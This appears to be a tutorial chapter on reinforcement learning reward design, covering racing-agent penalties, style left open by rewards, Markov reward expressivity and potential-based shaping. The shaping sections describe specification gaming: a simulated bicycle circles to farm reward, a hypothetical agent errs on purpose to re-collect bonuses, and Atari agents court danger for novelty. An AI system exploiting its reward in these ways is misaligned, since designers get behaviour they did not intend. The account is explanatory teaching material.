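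The researchers tried several penalties based on an analysis of each collision. Their attempts to assign blame more accurately produced agents that stewards and test drivers judged much too aggressive. For the final races they chose a cruder rule, under which the agent lost reward for any collision, whoever caused it, and lost more if the collision was probably unacceptable. This may have worked better because an agent that is penalised only for its own faults has little reason to leave room for other drivers' mistakes.

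To test how much the penalties mattered, the researchers removed parts of them and ran races between teams of four cars. Without those parts, the agent drove noticeably more aggressively. As in the team sports game, the opponents used in training also affected the agent's behaviour. An agent that trained only against the game's built-in drivers became too aggressive, while one that trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive.

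Four copies of GT Sophy raced four of the world's best *Gran Turismo* players in July 2021 and lost by 86 points to 70. After changes to the training, the network and the rewards, they won a rematch that October by 104 to 52. The agent had learned enough etiquette to race against people, though it still broke the rules occasionally, as the human players did. In the last race of the rematch, the GT Sophy team received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings.

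### Cars, robots and chatbots

*Comparing driving behavior of humans and autonomous driving* gives efficiency and comfort as the priorities for passenger cars, whereas the aim in racing is to drive as fast as possible. Yet a reward for ordinary driving can leave comfort out. The agent in *A platform-agnostic deep reinforcement learning framework for effective Sim2Real transfer* has to keep to the right lane and overtake slower vehicles when necessary. It receives -1 if it crashes or leaves the road, and otherwise a weighted sum of terms for lane keeping, speed and driving in the correct direction.

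The weights can affect how assertively the agent drives, since a higher weight on speed makes overtaking more attractive. But none of the terms directly penalises hard braking or sudden acceleration, so the agent could earn a high reward while giving its passengers an unpleasant ride.

Wurman and colleagues expect similar difficulties with robots that work close to people, because nobody has specified precisely how such robots should behave. A robot arm could hand a worker a tool slowly and visibly, or it could lunge and stop just short of the worker's hand. The worker gets the tool unharmed either way, but would probably not want to stand next to the second robot for long. Likewise, a chatbot can give the same correct answer in one sentence or five paragraphs, and in a warm or curt tone. If its reward depended only on correctness, all these answers would earn the same amount.

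## Why maximising a task reward leaves style open

A chatbot rewarded only for correct answers will still have some tone after training, but the reward does not determine what that tone is.

A return is a sum of rewards, so two policies that differ only in features that don't affect the reward have the same return. Many tasks allow several such policies, or several whose returns are nearly equal, but training ends with only one. Since the reward does not favour that policy over the others, its style must come from something else, such as the network's initial settings, the actions the agent happened to try, or details of the learning algorithm. If the designer chose these for other reasons, the resulting style was not a design decision.

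Maximising a task reward also leaves style open when a policy acts at random some of the time. The policy may switch between several styles, but the reward does not determine how often it uses each one.

### Seventy routes with the same return

The 70 shortest routes across the 5 by 5 grid, which all return -8, differ in how often they turn:

| Turns | Routes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 18 |
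| 4 | 18 |
| 5 | 18 |
| 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 2 |

The two routes with a single turn follow the border, while 36 of the 70 routes pass through the centre square. A designer may strongly prefer one kind to the other, but both kinds have the same return.

There are even more optimal policies than routes, because a policy also specifies moves for squares the agent never visits. In 16 squares, right and down are equally good, and in the other eight only one move is best. That makes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, optimal policies, not counting those that choose at random.

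An agent that has learned every value exactly still has to choose between right and down in those 16 squares. Suppose its program breaks ties by picking the action that comes first in the list "up, down, left, right". The agent will go down four times and then right four times. If the programmer had typed "right" before "down", it would have followed the opposite border.

Flipping a coin at every tie looks neutral, but even this rule favours some styles over others. The agent follows one of the two borders with probability 1/8, because the first four flips only have to match. After that it is at the wall and has only one good move at each step. It takes one of the two routes with seven turns with probability only 1/64.

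Exploration also affects the route, especially before the values are exact. If the only reward is 1 at the goal, the first successful episode raises the estimate for just one of the two squares beside the goal, the one the agent came from. Later episodes are then more likely to finish through that square. With enough exploration, the tied moves end up with equal estimates, and the tie-breaking rule decides the route again. Potential-based shaping adds reward without changing which policies are optimal, so it would also leave all 70 routes tied.

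### Algorithms that search for different solutions

Solutions that earn the same reward are easy to count on a grid, but not in a task where a robot has to move its joints. Some researchers have therefore built algorithms that search for different ways to do the same task.

*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method called SMERL. It trains a single network that takes a number as an extra input, and each number produces a different policy. A second network is trained to predict the number from the states the agent visits, and the agent earns a bonus for making the number easy to predict. It receives this bonus only in episodes whose return is close to the best that an ordinary agent achieved, so it can't earn the bonus by behaving distinctively while doing the task badly.

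In one test, the agent had to cross an open square arena from one corner to the opposite one. The six policies from SMERL took clearly different paths to the goal. When the researchers trained six policies with an ordinary algorithm, nearly all the paths were straight.

They also trained five policies to move a simulated running robot to a target. The returns were -72, -77, -86, -87 and -133, so four nearly tied and one was clearly worse. The researchers then briefly applied a force to one of the robot's joints. With a medium force, the returns ranged from -223 to -1,239, and the policy that had been best without the force was second worst. Differences in movement that barely affect the return in training can affect it greatly once conditions change.

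Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, applied a similar idea to a simulated two-legged robot that earned reward for standing. They trained ten policies together, including a baseline trained on the task reward alone. Each of the others earned a bonus for keeping its typical joint positions and speeds far from those of the most similar policy in the set. If a policy's return fell below 90% of the baseline's, the algorithm gave the task reward more weight. The resulting policies included standing on both legs, standing on either leg with the other held forwards or backwards, standing with the legs spread, and stamping. Lowering the 90% threshold made the policies more varied.

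Both algorithms reward the agent for being different. Their results show that many good solutions exist, but not that ordinary training is equally likely to reach any of them. In the arena, the ordinary algorithm found a straight path almost every time, and a straight path is the quickest way across an open space. This suggests that ordinary training often favours some solutions over others.

In the team sports game at Electronic Arts, a different learning algorithm produced the agent that wandered with the ball, which is more direct evidence that the algorithm affects style. None of these experiments trained the same agent many times from different random starting points and measured how much its style varied, which would be the most direct test of the whole argument.

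### When the reward favours the wrong style

Sometimes the task reward does settle part of the style, and settles it badly. Suppose the second and fourth rows of the grid are flowerbeds (#), each with one gap:

```
S  .  .  .  .
#  #  #  .  #
.  .  .  .  .
#  #  .  #  #
.  .  .  .  G
```

To keep off the flowers, the agent has to go through the first gap, step back once to the left, and go through the second gap, which takes ten steps and gives a return of -10. Walking across the flowers takes only eight steps and gives -8. Trampling is therefore the best policy, and a better learning algorithm would only find it more reliably. The agent that ran along walls in Microsoft's test is another example.

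In the same grid, the eight-step routes all return -8, although they trample anywhere from one to five squares of flowers. Maximising the reward therefore guarantees that the agent tramples some flowers but does not determine how many squares.

The penalty needed depends on which of the two problems one has. Any penalty, however small, will break a tie. To keep the agent off the flowers altogether, the penalty for trampling a square has to be worth more than two steps.

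Retraining the agent a few times may not show why it has an ugly habit. If the habit appears every time, it could be part of the best policy, or it could come from a fixed tie-breaking rule like the list of actions above. A more informative test is to write a policy by hand that behaves as the designer wants and compare its return with the trained agent's. If the two are equal, the better style earns just as much reward, and the agent did not learn it.

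### When unscored features go to extremes

Writers on AI safety often make the stronger claim that an agent maximising an incomplete reward will push the features missing from that reward to extreme values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when this is true.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person values several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point one can increase only if another decreases. A robot maximises a score that covers only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score will be at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could still raise its score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed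 resources to increase one that the score includes, so the optimisation would not have settled.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and overall value is the sum of the four. No attribute can fall below 0, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Overall value is highest when each attribute is 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement will raise those two to about 7.1 each and reduce diversity and well-being to 0, for a total of about 14.

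The total could be far lower if diversity and well-being could become strongly negative. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give the exact condition under which an incomplete score can make the person arbitrarily worse off. The condition is roughly that no attribute can rise or fall without limit while the person's overall value stays above a fixed level.

Whether this applies to a style depends mainly on whether the style competes with the task. On the original grid it doesn't, because the agent saves no steps by turning more or less often, so nothing pushes the number of turns towards 1 or 7. With the flowerbeds, the two compete only until the agent finds an eight-step route, after which trampling more flowers gains nothing. A warehouse robot rewarded for parcels per hour is closer to the model. Each reduction in gentleness may save some time, so full optimisation would leave it handling parcels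 as roughly as the reward allows.

The theorem also assumes that optimisation runs to its limit. Real training often stops well before that, so an agent may never discover that rough handling is faster.

### A model whose reasoning mixed languages

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a language model that developed a style its developers had not planned. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and it earned reward only for a correct answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers.

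During training, the share of problems DeepSeek's model solved in a single attempt at AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the switching to the base model, which had learned from text in several languages, mostly English and Chinese. This fits the argument that an agent's style can come from its starting point.

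For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a style reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. If the reasoning should be in Chinese and 80 of its 100 words are, this reward is 0.8. DeepSeek also first trained this model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, so the style reward was not the only change.

A comparison on a smaller model, with about seven billion parameters, isolates the effect better. The style reward kept the language of the model's reasoning consistent, whereas without it the model mixed languages more as training continued. Mathematics results were about the same with or without the reward, but programming results were slightly worse with it. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find the output easier to read. It did not repeat the comparison on the full-sized model, so the effect on that model's performance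 is unknown.

If a style reward lowers performance, the original style may have been useful. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* that mixing languages helps some models to reason. Their example is the English word "undefined", which in mathematics is less ambiguous than its Chinese equivalents and shorter for the model to write. In a separate small model, they found that mixing increased during training and that mixed-language answers tended to earn more reward than the others.

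Their main experiment used QwQ-32B-Preview, another model that mixes the two languages. When they blocked it from writing English in response to Chinese questions, its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell by 5.6 percentage points. But the same restriction improved its accuracy on fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese university entrance exam. The experiment may also overstate how much using one language reduces accuracy, because the model was not trained under the restriction, whereas a model trained with a language reward can adapt to it.

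Li and colleagues also tested DeepSeek's models. On Chinese questions, R1-Zero switched languages in 10.9% of its answers, but R1, the model with the style reward, surprisingly did so in 27.1%. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always took the most probable next word, whereas DeepSeek's own tests sampled among probable words. So it is uncertain how much the style reward changed R1's behaviour in practice.

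*Think Natively* (2025) reports that removing a language reward made a model more accurate, but the model then answered every question in English, whatever language the question was in. The accuracy reward seems to have favoured English, which gave better results, rather than leaving the choice of language open. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) reports the opposite for translation between Tibetan and Chinese. A model rewarded only for preserving the meaning often mixed the two languages, and adding a reward for consistency also improved how well it preserved the meaning.

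### Would a complete reward solve the problem?

One might object that these rewards were incomplete, and that nothing would be left open if the designer also scored the turns, the flowers and the choice of language.

The reward hypothesis, from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, supports this objection. It is the claim that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. A preference about style is a kind of purpose, so if the hypothesis is true, some reward should express it.

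Adding a term to the reward can specify many styles. On the 5 by 5 grid, for example, a small penalty on the nine interior squares leaves only the two border routes optimal. But *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some preferences cannot be expressed with a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. The paper defines a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. Under each definition, there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works.

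"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" uses a style as its simplest example. The agent moves on a grid, its state is its position, and the task is "always move in the same direction". Any of the four directions will do, so four policies are acceptable. No Markov reward makes all four better than every other policy, because a position does not record which way the agent came from. A reward based on position and action therefore can't distinguish carrying on from turning.

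A smaller example shows how such a proof works. An agent goes through two junctions, turning left or right at each, and the designer wants the two turns to be different. Suppose the reward depends only on the junction and the turn, and "left, right" and "right, left" both earn the highest possible return, V. Together, these two routes include one left and one right turn at each junction. So do "left, left" and "right, right", so each pair has the same total return, 2V. Neither of the unwanted routes can earn more than V, so both earn exactly V. Any such reward that makes the two wanted routes optimal therefore makes the unwanted ones optimal too.

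Some of the impossible cases matter less, such as one that requires a particular action in a state the agent can never reach. Policies that differ only in such a state always have the same return, but they also behave identically, so a designer has little reason to mind.

Abel and colleagues also generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a reward existed for each set. In nearly all settings, some sets had no reward, and this became more common as the acceptable policies grew less alike. More sets had a reward when acceptable policies could earn slightly different returns, as long as each earned more than every unacceptable one. Because the sets were random rather than ones designers would want, the experiment does not show how often the problem would arise in practice.

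Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding a suitable reward when one exists. They tested it on a small grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent sometimes slipped sideways. The acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent would move in a safe direction and wait for a slip to carry it forward. An agent trained with the constructed reward quickly learned this behaviour. An agent trained with the usual reward, +1 for the goal and -1 for the fire, never quite did, because that reward favoured less cautious policies.

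The algorithm needs a full description of the environment and of the acceptable policies, but someone who can list all those policies has little need for reinforcement learning to find one. A reward that works in one environment may also fail in another, and for some tasks no single reward works in every environment, even though each environment has a reward that suits it.

### Giving the reward a memory

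The two junctions pose no problem if the reward can depend on the agent's earlier actions, because it can then be 1 when the second turn differs from the first and 0 otherwise.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* works out which preferences this solution covers. If a reward may depend on the whole history, the designer's preferences need only satisfy four standard conditions from the theory of rational choice. The designer must be able to compare any two prospects, and the comparisons must not be circular. Mixing each of two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, must not change which of the two is better. And if one prospect is better than a second, and the second better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the middle one. The reward for each step is then the change that step makes to the value of the history so far.

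A Markov reward requires a fifth condition. Adding the same step to the beginning of two histories may shrink the difference between them, but it must not reverse which one is preferred. The designer's preferences at the two junctions violate this condition, because the designer prefers the second turn to be in the opposite direction to the first.

Remembering the whole history is rarely practical, since it grows with every step, but a little memory is often enough. At the junctions the agent needs to remember one earlier turn, and on the grid it needs the direction of its last move, which roughly quadruples the number of states. Researchers use "reward machines" to track this information. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that they store just enough of the past to turn a history-based reward back into a Markov one, so that ordinary learning algorithms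 still work. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), an agent in a simulated office earns 1, 2 and 10 for completing three tasks in a set order, and the machine records how many it has completed.

Other extensions allow other kinds of goals. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a reward with several numbers can pick out any set of deterministic policies. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) point to work from 2025 on goals such as keeping a total within a range. A designer might want such a goal for a character who should be somewhat restless but not frantic.

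Variety is harder to express through a reward. Suppose a game designer wants a guard to patrol unpredictably, choosing at random among the 70 routes. If each episode is rewarded separately, the guard's expected return is the average return of the routes it chooses. That average can't be higher than the return of the best route, so always taking the best route is at least as good as choosing at random. The designer can give every route the same return, but can't make random choice the only optimal policy, even with a reward that depends on the whole history of the episode.

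Some limits on averages cause a similar problem. A plan that breaks the limit by itself may be acceptable when combined with another that stays well within it. The ranking of two plans can then depend on what they are combined with, which violates independence, the third condition above.

### Finding the right reward in practice

Even where a suitable reward exists, a designer can fail to write it by including every relevant feature but scoring some of them wrongly. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model but assumes that the agent's objective covers every attribute people value, and still finds conditions under which maximising that objective is catastrophic. Similarly, a designer who rewards both speed and gentleness can end up with a rough robot by giving speed too much weight.

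Roy, Girgis and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to video game characters in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They accept that every task might in principle have a suitable reward, but point out that it need not be simple, and that for a rich behaviour it may be too complex for a person to work out.

A correct reward can still produce the wrong behaviour, because current algorithms for training neural networks do not reliably find the optimal policy. In practice, engineers look for a reward that leads their particular algorithm to a policy they find satisfactory. If they later change the algorithm, they may have to look for a new reward.

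## How reward shaping supplies a dense learning signal

An agent may take far too long to find a good policy, even if its reward ranks every policy correctly. To shorten the search, designers add a shaping reward for progress.

### Twenty correct choices in a row

Suppose an agent has to make 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options. A mistake sends it back to the start, and the only reward comes after the 20th correct choice. If the agent chooses at random, it needs 2,097,150 steps on average to earn that reward once.

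Each extra choice roughly doubles the wait. Let Eₙ be the average number of steps needed to get n choices right in a row. The agent takes Eₙ₋₁ steps to get n − 1 right and one more step for the next choice, and half the time it then has to start again:

Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + ½Eₙ

Solving for Eₙ gives Eₙ = 2Eₙ₋₁ + 2. One correct choice therefore takes 2 steps on average, two in a row take 6, three take 14, and 20 take 2²¹ − 2.

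Now suppose the agent also receives a reward of 1 for each correct choice and remembers which option earned it. It then has to guess only once at each position. A correct guess at position k takes one step. After a wrong guess, the agent repeats the k − 1 choices it already knows and picks the other option, which makes k + 1 steps in all. On average, position k therefore takes 1 + k/2 steps, and all 20 positions together take 125.

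But the bonus lets the agent earn reward without finishing. It can make 19 correct choices, make a mistake on purpose, and collect the same 19 bonuses again. Without discounting or a time limit, it earns more by never finishing, however large the final reward is.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

The word "shaping" comes from animal training, where the psychologist B. F. Skinner used it for rewarding behaviour that comes closer and closer to what the trainer wants. To teach a pigeon to peck a spot on a wall, a trainer might first reward it for turning towards the spot, later only for approaching it, and finally only for pecking it. The trainer stops rewarding the easier behaviour once the pigeon has learned it, whereas a shaping reward in reinforcement learning often stays the same throughout training, so the agent can keep collecting it.

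In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that in their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward whenever it approached the goal and lost nothing when it moved away.

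The rewards in Klassen's slides, applied here to a simplified track, show how such a fault arises. Four squares form a loop. The agent can ride forward to the next square or stand still, and either action gives a reward of −1. From the fourth square it can also leave for the goal, which gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode. To encourage the agent to ride, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every forward step.

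Each forward step now earns 2, so a lap earns 8, and 13 laps earn 104, which is more than the 100 for reaching the goal. The agent can still go to the goal afterwards, and each lap it rides first adds another 8, so without discounting it should always ride one more lap. With discounting, riding forever is worth 2/(1 − γ), which exceeds 100 if γ is above 0.98.

### Rewarding the change in a score

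Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) found a general way to avoid this fault. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, which usually estimates how promising the state is. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

On the loop, the four squares could have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 0. Without discounting, the rewards are then as follows:

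| Move | Task reward only | With 3 per forward step | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, from square 1, 2 or 3 | -1 | 2 | 2 |
| Forward, from square 4 to square 1 | -1 | 2 | -10 |
| Standing still | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| From square 4 to the goal | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| A full lap | -4 | 8 | -4 |

The agent still earns 2 for each of the three steps towards the exit, but if it rides past the exit, it loses all the shaping reward it gained. It therefore earns the same total for a lap as it would without shaping.

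Ng and colleagues proved that adding a shaping reward derived from any potential function leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, under certain conditions on how episodes end.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose an episode visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The potential of s₁ appears once as +γΦ(s₁) and once as −γΦ(s₁), so it cancels. The potential of s₂ cancels in the same way. Only the two ends remain, and for an episode of N steps the result is

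return with shaping = return without shaping + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential of the last state is 0, the term with s_N disappears. It also disappears in a task that never ends if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because γᴺ shrinks towards 0. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions cannot affect because it depends only on the starting state.

Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount. This preserves the order of all policies and the gaps between them, not just which policy is best. As Klassen notes, near-optimal policies stay near-optimal, which matters because training seldom reaches the optimum. Policies with equal returns also stay equal, such as those that follow the grid's 70 shortest routes.

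### Choosing a potential

On the 5 by 5 grid, a natural potential is minus the number of steps to the goal. Without discounting, the agent then receives these rewards:

| Step | Task reward | Shaping reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | -1 | 1 | 0 |
| Into the outer wall | -1 | 0 | -1 |
| Away from the goal | -1 | -1 | -2 |

With shaping, an eight-step crossing returns 0 instead of -8, and a ten-step crossing returns -2 instead of -10. Both returns rise by the same amount, 8, but the agent can now tell a good step from a bad one as soon as it takes it. Before, it had to wait for information about the goal to spread back one square per episode.

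The optimal value function can serve as the potential. Klassen points out that all the optimal values then become 0, which makes learning easy. A designer who knew this function would have little need for learning, but an estimate can also help. In a grid where moves succeed with probability 0.8, Ng and colleagues estimated the value as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They tested this potential and another half its size, and agents learned faster with either than without shaping.

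They also tested a grid where the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal, which makes five subgoals. Their simplest potential assumed that every subgoal takes equally long. If the whole task takes about 40 steps, each subgoal takes about 8. An agent that has reached two subgoals is on average halfway to the third, so it has 2.5 subgoals, or about 20 steps, left, and the potential is -20.

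### Where an episode ends

The condition on end states is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. An agent that starts from a state with potential 0 gets 1,000γ for the first ending and 100 + 10γ for the second. If γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent prefers the first ending, even though its original reward is 0.

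The leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) causes the problem because the agent's actions determine where the episode ends. Grześ had earlier suggested setting the shaping reward for the final step to 0, but the agent would still keep the shaping reward it collected on the way there. The potential of the last state has to be 0 instead. The final step then cancels all the shaping reward the agent has gained or lost. The move to the goal on the loop therefore earns 91 rather than 100.

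The same rule applies when a time limit stops an episode before the task is finished. The agent's last state must have potential 0 in that episode, but it can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

Grześ also discusses tasks in which several agents learn together. Each agent's best policy may then depend on what the others do, so researchers look for Nash equilibria, combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. Potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, but here too a nonzero potential at the end of an episode can create a new one. Shaping could still affect which equilibrium the agents reach, since it changes what they try early in training.

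### What the theorem says about other bonuses

Ng and colleagues also proved that for any added reward F that is not potential-based, there is some environment in which adding it leads to a suboptimal policy. A designer who knows nothing about the environment or the task reward can therefore rely only on potential-based shaping.

Other bonuses can also be harmless. If the designer of the loop had added 0.5 per forward step instead of 3, a lap would earn -2, and the agent would still do best to leave at the first opportunity, because the penalty for riding exceeds the bonus. If the penalty were only 0.1 per step, the same bonus would again make the agent ride in circles. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by identifying every change to a reward that preserves the optimal policies of a given task.

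### A head start for the value estimates

Potential-based shaping has a simple interpretation for agents that learn values. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares two Q-learning agents. One receives shaping rewards. The other does not, but its initial estimate for every action in a state s is higher by Φ(s). For the agent with shaping, the correction to an estimate is proportional to

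r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

For the agent with raised estimates, it is proportional to

r + γ[max Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

These are the same expression in a different order. If both agents have the same experiences, they make the same corrections, and their estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, so it does not affect which action looks best or by how much. The two agents therefore choose each action with the same probability under the ε-greedy rule, the Boltzmann rule or any other rule that depends only on differences between estimates.

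Shaping thus gives the agent better initial value estimates. If the estimates fit in a table, a designer can write the potential into the table and leave the reward unchanged. A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so changing the reward is usually easier.

The equivalence also shows that shaping can slow learning. If a designer reversed the potential on the grid, the agent would earn reward for moving away from the goal. The optimal policies would stay the same, but the agent would start by exploring the wrong corner. Wiewiora also warns about potentials that make the estimates too low, because the number of steps the agent needs to find the goal can then grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the estimates are too high, the agent tries untested actions more systematically, and in a deterministic environment the number of steps grows only polynomially.

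### A running humanoid

Many reports that shaping speeds up learning come from grids and other small problems. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) tested shaping on a harder problem in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They trained a simulated MIT Humanoid robot to run and turn at user-commanded speeds. The policy set targets for ten leg joints 100 times a second.

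The baseline reward scored how well the robot matched the commanded speeds. It also penalised jerky actions, high motor torques, movements close to the joints' limits and episodes that ended early, for example because the robot tipped too far. The researchers adjusted the weights of these terms until the robot ran reasonably well, then kept those weights fixed.

They then added three common posture terms, which rewarded an upright body, a body height of 0.6 metres, and legs that were symmetrical and did not turn inwards or outwards. The direct version rewarded the robot's current posture at every step. In the potential-based version, the posture score served as the potential, so the robot earned reward only when its posture improved and lost reward when it worsened. A robot that stood perfectly upright for ten seconds would collect the direct reward 1,000 times, but would gain nothing more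 from the potential-based one after reaching that posture.

Jeon and colleagues trained each version ten times and compared the results using only the baseline reward. All three versions reached similar returns within 1,000 rounds of training, or about half an hour. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and ended slightly higher. The small gain is unsurprising because the baseline reward was already dense. The potential-based version was also more consistent between runs, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for the direct version and 2.03 for the baseline.

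The robots trained on the baseline alone ran with their legs turned inwards and often fell in fast turns. Jeon and colleagues think this stance gave sideways stability early in training, and that the robots never unlearned it. Both kinds of posture reward corrected it. Potential-based shaping should not change which gait is best, so the baseline robots had probably settled on an inferior policy, and shaping led the learning algorithm to a better one.

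The two versions differed more in how strictly the robot followed the posture terms. Its average body height was 0.596 metres with the direct reward, very close to the designer's target, and 0.639 metres with the potential-based reward. The direct reward had become part of the robot's objective, whereas the potential-based reward left it freer to settle at a height that suited running.

Potential-based shaping made the weights easier to choose. The researchers added one posture term at a time and varied its weight from a tenth of the chosen value to ten times that value. Agents trained with potential-based shaping performed much the same at every weight. When the terms were instead added directly to the reward with large weights, agents learned to maintain their posture at the expense of the task. The reward for staying upright was especially harmful, because a running body sways and leans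 into turns. The evidence comes from a single simulated robot and one learning algorithm, but it suggests that potential-based shaping can make weights easier to choose even where it saves little training time.

### Leaving out the discount

*Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) states that the theorem requires the shaping reward to use the same discount factor as the agent. Jeon and colleagues found training unstable when they followed this rule, so they used a discount factor of 1 in the shaping reward and 0.99 for the agent's return. They acknowledge that this technically gives up the theorem's guarantee.

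A line of algebra shows how much they gave up:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is exact potential-based shaping, and the rest is a direct reward worth 1% of the potential. In the main comparison, the posture terms had weights of 5, 2 and 1 in the direct version and 1 each in the potential-based version, so this remaining direct reward was 100 to 500 times weaker than the direct version's.

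The exact formula can also give misleading signals. If γ is 0.99 and the robot's posture score rises from 0.9 to 0.905, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.9, or about −0.004, so the robot loses reward for a small improvement. At 100 steps a second, many improvements will be small. These errors cancel out over a whole episode, but the agent receives them one at a time while it is learning.

### Shifted potentials

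*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) examines when an agent can use shaping signals. An untried action keeps its initial value estimate, Q₀. The first time the agent tries it, the estimate rises only if the combined reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. Useful shaping should therefore bring the combined reward above this threshold for steps that make progress and below it for other steps.

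Even with a perfect potential, an agent may learn slowly if its initial value estimates are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko used the optimal value function as the potential on a 25 by 25 grid with a reward only at the goal. Agents whose estimates all started at 0 learned quickly, but those whose estimates started at 1 or -1 had not learned to cross the grid efficiently after 100,000 steps. With estimates of 1, an agent has to try every action, perhaps several times, before it can identify the best one. With estimates of -1, even a poor action can look good after one attempt, so the agent keeps repeating it.

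Their remedy is to add the same constant to the potential of every state except those where an episode ends. This leaves the differences in potential between those states unchanged, but because of discounting it shifts every shaping reward between them. To raise each of these rewards by b, the designer adds −b/(1 − γ) to the potentials, where γ is the discount factor. For example, suppose the agent receives −1 per step, its estimates start at 0 and γ is 0.95. Then b should be 1 to cancel the −1, so the designer subtracts 20 from the potentials.

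One experiment used a grid with a potential based on the exact distance to the goal. When the only reward was at the goal, agents found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if the shift in the potential matched their initial estimates. With a reward of -1 per step, agents with the right shift either learned very quickly or not at all.

The failures came from the way episodes ended. After the shift, ordinary squares had potentials around -20, while the last state of an episode had to have a potential of 0. An agent therefore gained a reward of nearly 20 whenever an episode ended, even if it had merely run out of time. Some agents kept returning to a square where time had once run out instead of looking for the goal. In theory, they would still have found the best policy eventually, but not within the training budget.

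The shift also helped a neural network agent on Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to build up speed. The car receives -1 per step, and Müller and Kudenko used its speed as the potential. Of the values tested for b, only 0 and 1 let agents solve the task reliably, and 1, which cancels the step penalty, gave the best policies.

### Shaping that depends on the agent's actions

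When designers do not know enough about a task to write a potential function, they often reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations instead. *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which players must get past many dangers before they score any points, is a standard test for these novelty bonuses. But an agent can pursue novelty for its own sake. Researchers have seen agents in this game take needless risks around dangerous enemies, which they call "dancing with skulls".

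A novelty bonus becomes a potential-based reward if everything the agent earned from it is deducted at the end of the episode. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, found that this fails in long episodes. The agents they trained this way never scored a point. Because of discounting, a late deduction must be much larger than the early bonus it cancels. If γ is 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a 1,000-step episode requires a deduction of about 23,000 at the end.

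Another method gradually reduces the bonus to 0, much as Skinner withdrew the reward for easier behaviour. Agents trained this way did well at first, but their scores fell as the bonus disappeared halfway through training, and they did not recover.

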